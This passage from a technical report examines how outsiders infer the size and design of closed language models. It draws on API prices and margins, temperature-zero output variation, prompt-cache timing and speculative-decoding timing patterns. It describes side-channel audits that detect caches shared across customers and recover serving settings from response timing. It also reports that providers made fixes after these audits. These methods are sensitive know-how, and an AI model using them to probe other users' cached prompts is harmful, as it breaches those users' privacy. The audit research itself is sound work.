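| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000 to 1,030,000 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
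| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues reject the estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro because no other model in their data was as expensive. They call the other estimates plausible orders of magnitude, but most of these probably also rely on extending the curve well beyond the models used to fit it. The ranges for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all start above 2.8 trillion parameters, which is Sacra's figure for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model released three months after they collected their data.

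The size estimates also depend too much on the choice of year. GPT-5.2 came out three months before GPT-5.4 and had a lower price, yet its estimated size is more than six times as large. With the 2026 curve, GPT-5.2 would have about 5.6 trillion parameters instead of 74 trillion.

Margins probably inflate all these estimates. Companies that sell open-weight models compete with others selling the same weights, while only OpenAI and its partners can sell GPT-5.4. If OpenAI's market position lets it charge four times what an open-weight provider would for a model of the same size, the 2026 curve overestimates GPT-5.4's size by a factor of 16. The model would then have about 700 billion parameters instead of 11 trillion.

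### Price changes without a change in size

In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said the model was exactly the same and that the company had improved the software used to serve it. An outsider who assumed a constant margin and constant efficiency would have concluded that o3 had shrunk to a fifth of its size.

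Similar price gaps exist between models known to be the same size. According to MIRI, Amazon's cloud service charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, although both have 70 billion parameters.

A price can also stay the same while the model changes. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the same for Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. Newer chips and better software normally make a model of a given size cheaper to serve, so either the later model used more computation per token or Anthropic's margin grew, and the price alone can't distinguish between the two.

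Companies also set prices according to demand. In an interview summarized by Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* (a weak source), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, says the company kept the prices of its model tiers stable for about three years, except for a cut to Opus with version 4.5. Customers had been using Sonnet for problems that suited Opus because Opus seemed too expensive. Efficiency gains made the cut possible, but Anthropic chose when to pass them on.

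### What companies have disclosed about margins

DeepSeek provided unusually direct evidence in March 2025, when it published a day's serving costs for its open-weight models V3 and R1. Both have 671 billion total parameters. They ran on an average of about 227 servers with eight chips each, which would cost $87,072 per day at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have taken in $562,027, about 6.5 times the cost.

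DeepSeek noted that its actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the app and website were free, and customers got discounts at night. But an outsider estimating R1's size from its list price would need the hypothetical figure. An outsider who assumed that DeepSeek only broke even at that price would have estimated about 4.4 trillion total parameters, 6.5 times the true number.

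Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing contain a looser limit. The company reports what it calls compute efficiency, which is its revenue divided by its spending on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025. According to Sacra, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, a ratio of 1.72.

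That spending includes more than serving customers, so serving cost at most 58% of revenue. On average, Anthropic's customers therefore paid at least 1.72 times what it cost to serve them. If this average applied to the model in the first example, with its input price of $2, the maximum would fall from 1.2 trillion active parameters to about 700 billion. But the ratio covers all of Anthropic's models and its subscriptions, so the margin on any one model could be higher or lower.

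The filings' ratio sets no upper limit on the margin, and published figures vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on serving models rose from about 38% to more than 70% within a year, according to the economist DeLong. Palazzolo uses a higher figure, 85%, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is also the margin on serving, the model in the example would have 180 billion active parameters, compared with 360 billion at 70% and 744 billion at 38%.

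Chip costs also change. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts. An outsider who still assumed $3 per chip-hour would have underestimated chip costs and, for the same price and margin, overestimated the size of the models.

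## Does variation at temperature zero show that a model is a mixture of experts?

Size estimates from speed and price depend on whether a closed model is a mixture of experts (MoE), because an MoE uses only some of its weights for each token. Since 2023, some outsiders have tried to infer this from the fact that commercial APIs often give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero. The answers should be identical, because at that setting a model always picks the most likely token.

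Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five models through their APIs on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings that should have made the answers repeatable. Accuracy on the same task varied by up to 15% between runs. Picking the best of the ten answers to each question instead of the worst changed the score by up to 70%. No model gave consistent outputs on every task. Atıl and colleagues suspected that the outputs varied partly because the servers process several users' requests together in batches. Batching could change an answer in two main ways, only one of which requires an MoE model.

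### The argument for a mixture of experts

In August 2023 the blogger Sherman Chann repeatedly sent the same prompt to several OpenAI models at temperature zero and counted the distinct answers. GPT-4 gave about 12 distinct answers in 30 tries, compared with fewer than 4 for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 3 for the older text-davinci-003. Chann concluded that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model and that this design caused the variation.

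The mechanism came from a paper published that month. In many MoE designs, each expert has a *capacity*, a maximum number of tokens it can process from one batch. Schmalbach, in *How Does Mixture-of-Experts Routing Affect LLM Repeatability?*, gives the formula used in Google's Switch Transformer, an early MoE model:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With four tokens, two experts and a capacity factor of 1, each expert has room for two tokens. The table shows what happens to one customer's token in two batches, assuming the server assigns places in order.

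| Place in the batch | Expert wanted, first batch | Result | Expert wanted, second batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (another user) | A | A | A | A |
| 2 (another user) | B | B | A | A |
| 3 (the customer) | A | A | A | No room |
| 4 (another user) | B | B | B | B |

The customer's token is the same in both batches, but in the second, other users' tokens have filled expert A. According to *MegaBlocks* (2022), the model then sends the customer's token to no expert, and its vector continues to the next layer without the expert's contribution. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023), the paper Chann relied on, points out that a model whose tokens compete in this way is deterministic only for a whole batch, not for each user's text.

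This argument is attractive because a dense model has no experts that can fill up. Losing an expert's contribution is also a much larger change than a rounding error, which could explain why GPT-4 varied so much.

But Puigcerver and colleagues were describing a property of routing algorithms in a paper on image recognition, and Chann had no access to OpenAI's servers. An MoE model doesn't need limited buffers. In the *MegaBlocks* experiments, models reached their lowest error when the buffers grew to fit every token, so developers have a reason not to drop any. Even in the Switch Transformer experiments, the model usually dropped fewer than 1% of tokens.

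Other users can also affect a token's route even when no buffer is full. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that saves time by loading fewer experts. It guarantees each token its top few choices, then fills the remaining places with experts that other tokens in the batch already need. At a batch size of 16, this cut the time spent in the MoE layers by 39% on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and by 15% on one with 235 billion, with no significant loss of accuracy. If a provider used such a router, its answers would depend on other users' prompts, as Chann proposed, but through a different mechanism.

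### Rounding changes answers in dense models too

The rival explanation starts from the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. In the usual 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Near 10²⁰ this format can store only multiples of 16,384, so the 0.1 in the first line disappears.

The same effect can change a model's choice of token. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 8 and 16 are multiples of 0.0625. Suppose a token's logit is the sum of 8 and four terms of 0.03. Adding the small terms to 8 one at a time leaves 8, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the small terms together first gives 0.12, and the total rounds to 8.125. Another token with a logit of 8.0625 would be chosen over it in the first case but not the second. Chips usually add in a more precise format and round afterward, so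 real differences are smaller, but a model performs billions of additions per token.

The order of addition depends on the batch because the software splits long sums into blocks, and the fastest way to split them varies with batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterministic output. A customer's answer can therefore change because the server is busier, even if the model is not a mixture of experts.

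Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs in four dense models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other questions, in batches of 2 to 16, on three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation grew with batch size but was nearly the same on all four chips.

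The amount of variation was also similar across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so an outsider can't use it to estimate a model's size.

### What happened with a fixed order of addition

Horace He tested the rounding explanation directly in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The post attributes the variation to changes in load, which change the batch size, and adds that models served from CPUs or Google's TPU chips are affected as well. Many engineers had blamed parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order, but the post argues, in a passage that Willison quotes, that a typical pass through a language model usually contains no operation with that problem.

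According to Schmalbach, a Qwen3 model in the experiment answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City".

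The lab then switched to *batch-invariant kernels*, programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical.

The Qwen3 model in this test was an MoE with 235 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8. The new kernels fixed the order of addition but did not increase the number of tokens each expert could accept, so if full buffers had been displacing tokens, some of the variation should have remained. The test would also have strained limited buffers, because copies of the same prompt tend to choose the same experts and would fill their buffers quickly in a shared batch. An MoE model can therefore be perfectly repeatable, and rounding was a necessary cause of the variation in this case.

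The experts may still have made the rounding errors worse. Schmalbach notes that the lab published no record of which experts the model used, so nobody can tell how many of the 80 answers came from a change in experts.

Providers have a financial reason to tolerate the variation, because removing it slows the model down. On a dense Qwen3-8B model, the lab's test workload took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with an improved batch-invariant version. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput drop of up to 52% for Llama 3 models when the serving program SGLang runs in deterministic mode. Most hosted models, dense or not, will probably keep varying.

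### Why counting distinct answers misleads

Each token is a chance for two runs to diverge, and everything after the first difference can also change, so longer answers are more likely to differ. If each token has a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of changing somewhere and a 1,000-token answer about 63%. A model can therefore give more distinct answers just because its answers are longer, but Chann assumed in the comparison that more distinct answers meant a more variable calculation.

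How much a model's output varies also depends on the text. Small changes in the logits barely move a probability that is close to 0 or 1, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. A weak model that gets stuck repeating a phrase gives each next token a probability close to 1, so its output would hardly vary whatever its architecture. Fu and colleagues found very similar underlying variation across the models they tested. They conclude that differences in how much models' answers vary probably come from answer length and from how often the top tokens are almost tied. GPT-4 could have produced a larger number of distinct answers than older models for the same reasons.

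*Inference for Reasoning Models* directly compares dense and MoE models. Each model answered one prompt at temperature zero in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. In the first run, the dense Qwen3-8B gave two distinct answers and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B gave four, which seemed to support Chann, but five repetitions of the experiment did not reproduce these counts.

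| Model | Design | Distinct answers across the five settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | 3.8 on average |

The MoE models varied at least as much as the dense ones, but an outsider who counted two distinct answers could not have told which design produced them. The models also differ in size and family, and results from a single prompt are weak evidence about other prompts.

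Prompt length can even hide the effect. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that some batch dimensions happen to give the same result regardless of batch size, so an experimenter who chose a sequence length of 512 could measure no variation at all. In the same study, training models to favor one candidate token more clearly over the others reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% but also lowered accuracy. A developer's training method can therefore alter the number of changed tokens while the architecture stays the same.

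### Several installations behind one API

One model can give different answers for reasons other than batching. In a 2024 study of gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues treated the API as if it picked at random from a fixed set of outputs for each prompt. They suggested that OpenAI might be running copies of the model on different hardware, each with its own rounding. Their cost estimate assumed four possible outputs per prompt, which raised the number of queries needed to recover a full output from 25,000 to 133,000.

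A small set of recurring outputs is better explained by a few separate installations than by full expert buffers, because the mix of other users' tokens changes constantly and would tend to produce more varied outputs. It doesn't prove that there are separate installations, since a server that switches between a few ways of splitting its sums could also produce a small set.

Outputs can differ greatly between installations even when the model is dense. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested Qwen3-8B on 256 math problems with two programs for calculating attention. Switching programs changed the text of 52% to 55% of the answers, while repeated runs with the same program differed in under 1%. The switch changed 39% of answers for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for Mistral-7B, which are also dense. A dense model could therefore look highly variable if its provider ran the two programs on different servers.

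*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that GPT-4.1's logprobs for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks, and notes that successive requests to a commercial API probably reach different GPUs. OpenAI routes requests partly by chip type, and it has deprecated the system fingerprint, which might have helped customers tell its configurations apart.

### How experts amplify rounding errors

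MoE models can vary even when their buffers aren't full, because their routers can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one. Suppose a router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, and the eighth and ninth score 0.0501 and 0.0500. A rounding error of 0.0002 can swap them, which sends the token through an expert with entirely different weights. This can't happen in a dense model, where every token passes through the same weights.

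In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often rounding differences change which experts a model uses. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 math problems in SGLang, then recalculated the probability of each of the roughly 20 million tokens in a second program, Megatron, which does the same mathematics with different rounding. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens took a different route in at least one layer.

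To count the large changes, they used the function

F(τ) = share of tokens for which max(p/q, q/p) > τ

where p and q are the probabilities that the two programs gave the same token. For thresholds τ above 2, meaning that the probability had more than doubled or halved, the share was about ten times as high as for the dense Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues then forced the second program to use the experts that the first had chosen. The large changes became about a tenth as common, close to the level of the dense model. Because the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that the changed routes caused most of the excess.

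Large changes in token probabilities are therefore better evidence of a mixture of experts than variation alone. Doubling a token's probability from 20% to 40% requires its logit to rise by about 1 relative to the others, which is 16 rounding steps for bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16. But Ma and colleagues compared two different programs. Two batches on the same server may produce fewer large changes, so their factor of ten might not apply to a commercial API.

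Even a clear sign of MoE routing would not reveal the number of experts. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) studied rounding differences during training and found that dividing a model into finer experts made its routing much less reproducible but did not make its outputs differ more. The same may be true of a trained model.

### A test that could separate the causes

Variation at temperature zero mainly indicates that a provider batches requests without using batch-invariant software, or runs the model on more than one kind of installation. It is very weak evidence of an MoE design. For example, if 99% of hosted MoE models and 95% of hosted dense models show variation, observing it raises the probability that a model is an MoE from 50% to only 51%. Chann's counts could not establish whether GPT-4 is an MoE.

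A better test would look at the size and pattern of the changes, because the pattern should depend on the cause. The outsider would request one token of output for each of many prompts, repeat every request hundreds of times under light and heavy load, and record the logprobs. With only one token of output, earlier differences in the text can't affect the result.

| Cause | Possible in a dense model? | Expected pattern |
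|---|---|---|
| Rounding that depends on batch size | Yes | Mostly small changes that grow with load |
| Different installations | Yes | A few recurring values, even under light load |
| Rounding that changes the choice of expert | No | Small changes plus occasional large ones |
| Full expert buffers | No | Large changes that depend on what other users send |

A tester who controlled the server could keep the number and length of the other prompts fixed and change only their wording. In a dense model, the order of addition depends on the batch's dimensions, not its contents, so the answer to the test prompt should stay the same. In an MoE model, different wording sends the other tokens to different experts, which changes how many tokens each expert processes and how full its buffer is. A change in the answer on an otherwise fixed installation would therefore point to MoE. Repeating the test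 with batch-invariant kernels would then separate the effect of rounding from that of full buffers, because only the buffer effect should remain.

No study from 2026 appears to have run such a test on a commercial API. *Inference for Reasoning Models* comes closest, because one of its five settings used 128 identical prompts and another used 128 mixed ones. In the first run, the dense Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in both settings, as expected. But the experiments did not record which experts the MoE models used. Schmalbach also finds no broad public measurements of how often routes change in major MoE models or how much of the variation in their answers these changes cause.

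A customer who sends a burst of requests to a shared API can't know whether the server batches them together or which other requests join them. The customer would need reference measurements from dense and MoE models on similar hardware to judge whether large changes were unusually common. The test also requires logprobs, so it could work on OpenAI's models with reasoning turned off but not on GPT-6 Astra.

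## What do prompt caches and timing patterns reveal about how a model is served?

Prompt caching and speculative decoding change response times in regular ways, so outsiders can detect them and learn something about the software that runs a closed model. In one case, a cache also revealed part of a model's architecture.

### Why providers reuse only the beginning of a text

During prefill, each layer of a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a *key* and a *value*, and the KV cache stores them. In a *decoder-only* transformer, the usual design for chatbots, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If x(i, k) is the vector for token i after layer k, then

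x(i, k) = f(x(1, k−1), …, x(i, k−1))

The stored results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so changing the end of a text doesn't affect the results for its beginning. A server that has processed "The cat sat on the mat" can reuse its results for the first five words of "The cat sat on the sofa". It can't reuse them for "A cat sat on the mat", because the first word affects the results for all the others.

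Skipping prefill for the cached part of a prompt makes the first token arrive sooner, but the gain can be small. At the rate Epoch AI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,900 cached tokens would save about 45 milliseconds, which normal variation in network delay can easily hide.

### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for caching. They compared response times for fresh random texts, which no cache could contain, with response times for texts that began the same way as one sent shortly before. To find out whether customers shared a cache, they sent the earlier text from a different account.

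They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two curves:

D = max over t of [share of repeats answered by time t − share of fresh texts answered by time t]

If 60% of repeats but only 25% of fresh texts get a response within 0.4 seconds, then D, the largest such gap between the two sets, is at least 0.35. The test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if this probability was below one in 100 million. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests so that running more tests doesn't raise the overall risk of a false alarm. With 250 responses in each set, D must reach about 0.27 to pass the uncorrected threshold.

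The audit found caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their customers. A shared cache is a privacy risk because a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text, although Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts this way. The strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely but missed caches more likely. The test missed a cache at DeepSeek, so eight is a minimum.

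At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them what they had found. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, with 250 pairs of requests per setting. The prompts in each pair shared the first 3,891 of their 4,096 tokens. Fahey also examined the cached-token counts that some APIs report, and tested access through the marketplace OpenRouter, which by default sends all its customers' requests to a provider under its own account.

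| Provider | Other account, direct | Other account, through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Sharing in every response that reported a count | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing, by response time | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Sharing in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

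The providers had therefore separated their own customers, but OpenRouter undid that separation by using one account for all of its customers. The OpenAI result is the weakest because it fell short of Fahey's own criterion for detecting a cache from reported counts, which was hits in more than half of requests. But two random texts of that length would never match by accident, so even a few hits mean there was some sharing. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines the same problem in other relay services.

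Fahey's results also show that response time can be an unreliable sign of caching. When one account repeated its own texts on OpenAI, the API reported cache hits, but the timing test did not detect them. Repeats were 41 milliseconds faster on average, and the test did detect a gain of 42 milliseconds on Fireworks, so OpenAI's response times probably varied more. On Groq, the API also reported hits, but repeats took longer on average, 0.77 seconds compared with 0.46. A timing test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a provider has no cache.

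### What a cache revealed about an embedding model

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into a single vector, which customers use for search. OpenAI had not published its architecture, and an embedding model doesn't have to be decoder-only. It writes no text, so its designers could let every token draw on the whole input, as in a *bidirectional* transformer. Gu and colleagues inferred the design from the cache in four steps:

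1. The model responded faster to texts that shared a beginning with an earlier text but ended differently.
2. The server must therefore have reused work on the beginning alone.
3. In a bidirectional transformer, the results for the beginning depend on the end, so from the second layer on they would be wrong for the new text.
4. If the model is a transformer, it is therefore decoder-only.

The same reasoning applies to other designs. The table gives the speed-up to expect from each one if the customer changes only the end of a long text or only the beginning.

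| Design | Faster with a new ending? | Faster with a new beginning? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only transformer | Yes | No |
| Bidirectional transformer | No | No |
| Any model, with a store of finished answers | No | No |
| Recurrent model, which reads from left to right | Yes | No |
| Bidirectional model that processes separate chunks | Yes | Yes |

The observed speed-up rules out an ordinary bidirectional transformer and a cache of finished answers. It doesn't rule out a recurrent model, which can save its state partway through a text, so the conclusion depends on the model being a transformer. A model that splits long texts into chunks and combines the results could also produce the speed-up, unless changing only the beginning of the text removes it.

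The server might also have saved time on something other than the model's calculations. For example, OpenAI now chooses a machine partly by the first tokens of a prompt, so prompts with the same beginning tend to reach the same machine, which might respond faster for reasons unrelated to stored results. In that case, the speed-up should not depend on how much text the two requests share, whereas a speed-up from reusing stored results should grow with the length of the shared text.

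A decoder-only architecture is still the most likely explanation, because nearly all current language models are transformers and prompt caching is a standard feature of the software that serves them. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed it, so the inference still depends on a stated assumption. The providers' later fixes don't prevent this kind of inference, because an outsider can repeat texts within a single account.

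### What providers now disclose about their caches

Outsiders no longer need a statistical test to find most caches, because providers now document them. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it said the feature applied to prompts longer than 1,024 tokens, worked in steps of 128 tokens and halved the price of cached input. OpenAI's current documentation and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* give much more detail.

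| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 1,024 tokens | 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model |
| Minimum lifetime | 30 minutes or 12 hours | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| Price to store, relative to normal input | 1.25 or 2.5 times | 1.25 or 2 times |
| Price to reuse, relative to normal input | 10%, or 5% for two models | 10%, or 2.5% to 5% for some newer models |
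| Shared between organizations? | No | No |

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026, OpenAI cached prompts automatically, while Anthropic's customers had to mark the parts they wanted stored. Each company now offers both options.

OpenAI also says that cached results stay on individual machines, so a request can use them only if it reaches a machine that has them. Traffic above 15 requests per minute may overflow to other machines. A company that serves many customers through one OpenAI account can give each a separate key, which helps prevent customers from detecting one another's cached prompts.

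The number of cached tokens an API reports can reveal the length of a hidden message. GPT-5.5 stores a prompt's state only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, counted from the start of a hidden message that OpenAI adds. To calculate the number it reports, the API subtracts the hidden message's length from the stored length and rounds down to a multiple of 128. Suppose a customer repeats a 4,500-token prompt and the API reports 3,968 cached tokens. If the hidden message is shorter than 2,048 tokens, the stored part must have ended at token 4,096, so the hidden message is between 1 and 128 tokens long.

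For newer models, though, a reported cache hit is mainly a billing record. OpenAI warns that the minimum cache lifetime determines who gets the lower price but doesn't guarantee that the server reuses stored results or responds faster. Outsiders still have to measure response times to learn what the server did.

### Signs of speculative decoding

Speculative decoding affects how quickly tokens arrive after the first one, but not the delay before it. Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) explain in *Speedbumps* that each cycle of drafting and checking adds every drafted token before the first rejection, plus one token from the main model. Each cycle therefore produces at least one token, and more when the text is easy to predict.

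If each pass takes 30 milliseconds, six tokens generated without speculative decoding arrive at regular intervals over 180 milliseconds. With speculative decoding, three passes might produce three, one and two tokens, so the same six arrive in uneven groups within 90 milliseconds.

The text itself gives no sign of this, because the standard method preserves the main model's probabilities. If p(v) is the main model's probability for a token v and q(v) the drafter's, the system accepts a drafted v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)) and corrects for the rejections when it picks a replacement. The average chance of acceptance is

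Σ min(p(v), q(v)), summed over all tokens v

If the main model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the drafter gives them 80% and 20%, the chance of accepting a drafted token is 0.6 + 0.2, or 80%. The size of the token groups therefore depends on how closely the drafter's probabilities match the main model's.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr looked for this effect in OpenAI's models. They timed the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers.

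| Version | Speed on easy requests compared with hard ones |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | The same |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 and January 2024 | 10% faster |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Twice as fast |

OpenAI had evidently started using some technique that saves work on predictable text. In a token-by-token plot of one request, a delay followed by two very fast tokens became a regular pattern partway through the answer, as would happen if the model produced tokens in groups of three. Carlini and Nasr did not identify the technique. Skipping layers for easy tokens, as some models do, would also make easy requests faster, but it should shorten the intervals between easy tokens rather than group them. The grouping is therefore better evidence of speculative decoding than the speed alone.

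How tokens are grouped into packets can also mislead. Claude 3 sometimes sent several tokens in one network packet, which looks like speculative decoding but may only reflect how the server sends its output. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT sent tokens from the same pass in separate packets. An outsider therefore has to combine the number of tokens in each packet with the time between packets, and network delays make that time unreliable.

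An outsider who can see the groups clearly can recover the exact settings. Wei and colleagues did this for *lookahead decoding*, which drafts without a separate model by guessing that word sequences from earlier in the answer will recur. One setting, N, limits each pass to N − 1 tokens. They asked a small open-weight model to repeat the letter A 60 times, a highly predictable output, and the largest groups had 3, 4 and 5 tokens when N was 4, 5 and 6.

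Another setting is the number of guesses the program keeps for each word. The researchers asked the model to repeat several phrases that began with "I run". With two or three phrases, the program guessed the word after "run" correctly. With four, it missed that word every time because each new phrase had pushed out an older one, so it had to be keeping three guesses. This test used a research prototype, and a commercial service would be harder to test this way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that the number of accepted tokens varies markedly between requests, datasets and positions in the answer, so an outsider would need many prompts of different kinds.

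Providers can hide the pattern by collecting tokens from several passes before sending them, but then the text arrives in larger, less frequent chunks. Adding meaningless bytes to each packet hides the pattern only from someone watching the network, since the customer can still count the tokens.

Speculative decoding is now so common that detecting it is rarely surprising. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Google uses it in products including AI Overviews in Google Search, and that widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang include it.

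Changes in timing can show when a provider has altered its service. Carlini and Nasr trained a program to recognize timing patterns and tested it for a month. It kept working on Claude models, but on GPT-3.5 it suddenly became no better than guessing, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

### Why none of this gives a parameter count

Ellis and colleagues say that earlier work on cache timing recovered inputs rather than architecture. The embedding result is an exception, but it concerns the type of attention, not model size. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* found no clear link between model size and the strength of the cache signal.

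The amount of cached data doesn't reveal the model's total size either. For each token, the cache holds one key vector and one value vector per layer, about 65,000 numbers in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B. Attention produces these vectors, so replacing each feed-forward block with 100 experts would greatly increase the parameter count without enlarging the cache. A cache hit saves time by skipping prefill, so a size estimate based on the time saved depends on the unknown hardware, just like any other estimate based on the time to first token.

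The published caching terms are no more helpful for inferring a model's size or architecture. Anthropic sets the same 512-token minimum for caching a prompt on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, although Fable's input price is 80 times Haiku's for short prompts. It charges 10% of the input price to reuse cached text on Fable 5 but 2.5% on Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have lowered the rate because it made the cache smaller, found cheaper storage or accepted a lower margin.

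Timing patterns from speculative decoding don't reliably indicate a model's size. Carlini and Nasr found stronger patterns in the larger models of each family, but the patterns also grew stronger with each new version of GPT-4, which they attribute to better optimization. An outsider can't separate the effect of size from that of optimization, and a provider has more reason to speed up an expensive model.

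Evidence about how a model is served could still improve size estimates by replacing some of the assumptions behind them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses small rounding differences to identify the serving program, attention method and type of chip from prompts and answers alone. Across systems built from four serving programs, six attention methods and three types of chip, it identified every one correctly at temperature zero. If this also works on commercial APIs, outsiders estimating a model's size from its speed would no longer have to guess the type of chip, but they still wouldn't know the number of chips or the batch size.

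## Can what a model remembers reveal how large it is?

Size estimates based on speed and price depend on hardware and business decisions that outsiders cannot see. The facts a model can recall depend much less on either. A model can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it can't calculate the year a small museum opened. It has to store that year in its weights, so a model that can recall many such facts must be large enough to hold them.

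### How much space a fact takes

Suppose a model has memorized F unrelated facts of b bits each, and a parameter can hold at most c bits. Its parameter count N then satisfies

N ≥ F × b / c

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses founding years as an example. A typical institution could plausibly have been founded in any of about 500 years, so specifying the year takes about 9 bits. Li cites two experimental estimates of storage capacity, c, of about 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. A model that knew a billion founding years would therefore need at least 4.5 billion parameters at the lower capacity, or 2.5 billion at the higher one.

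A short test of a closed model gives only a very low bound on its size, and asking a billion questions is infeasible. Correct answers to 1,400 questions of 9 bits each, for example, would show only that the model has at least 3,500 parameters. Researchers therefore treat the test as a sample of all the facts the model has memorized, and use open-weight models to learn what size usually goes with a given score. The result is a statistical estimate rather than a strict lower bound, and it is reliable only if the closed model learned facts about as efficiently as the open ones did.

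### A test with 1,400 questions

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, released the first version of the paper in April 2026. The test has seven tiers of 200 questions, from common knowledge to facts that hardly appear on the web. GPT-5 generated 401 of the questions, but about 82% of those it proposed were in the two easiest tiers, because a model can only generate questions about facts it has learned. Most of the harder questions came from the public database Wikidata and from publication records of computer scientists.

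Li used six *landmark* models to sort questions into tiers, placing each question in the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
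| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | When did the journal *Cancer* first appear? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

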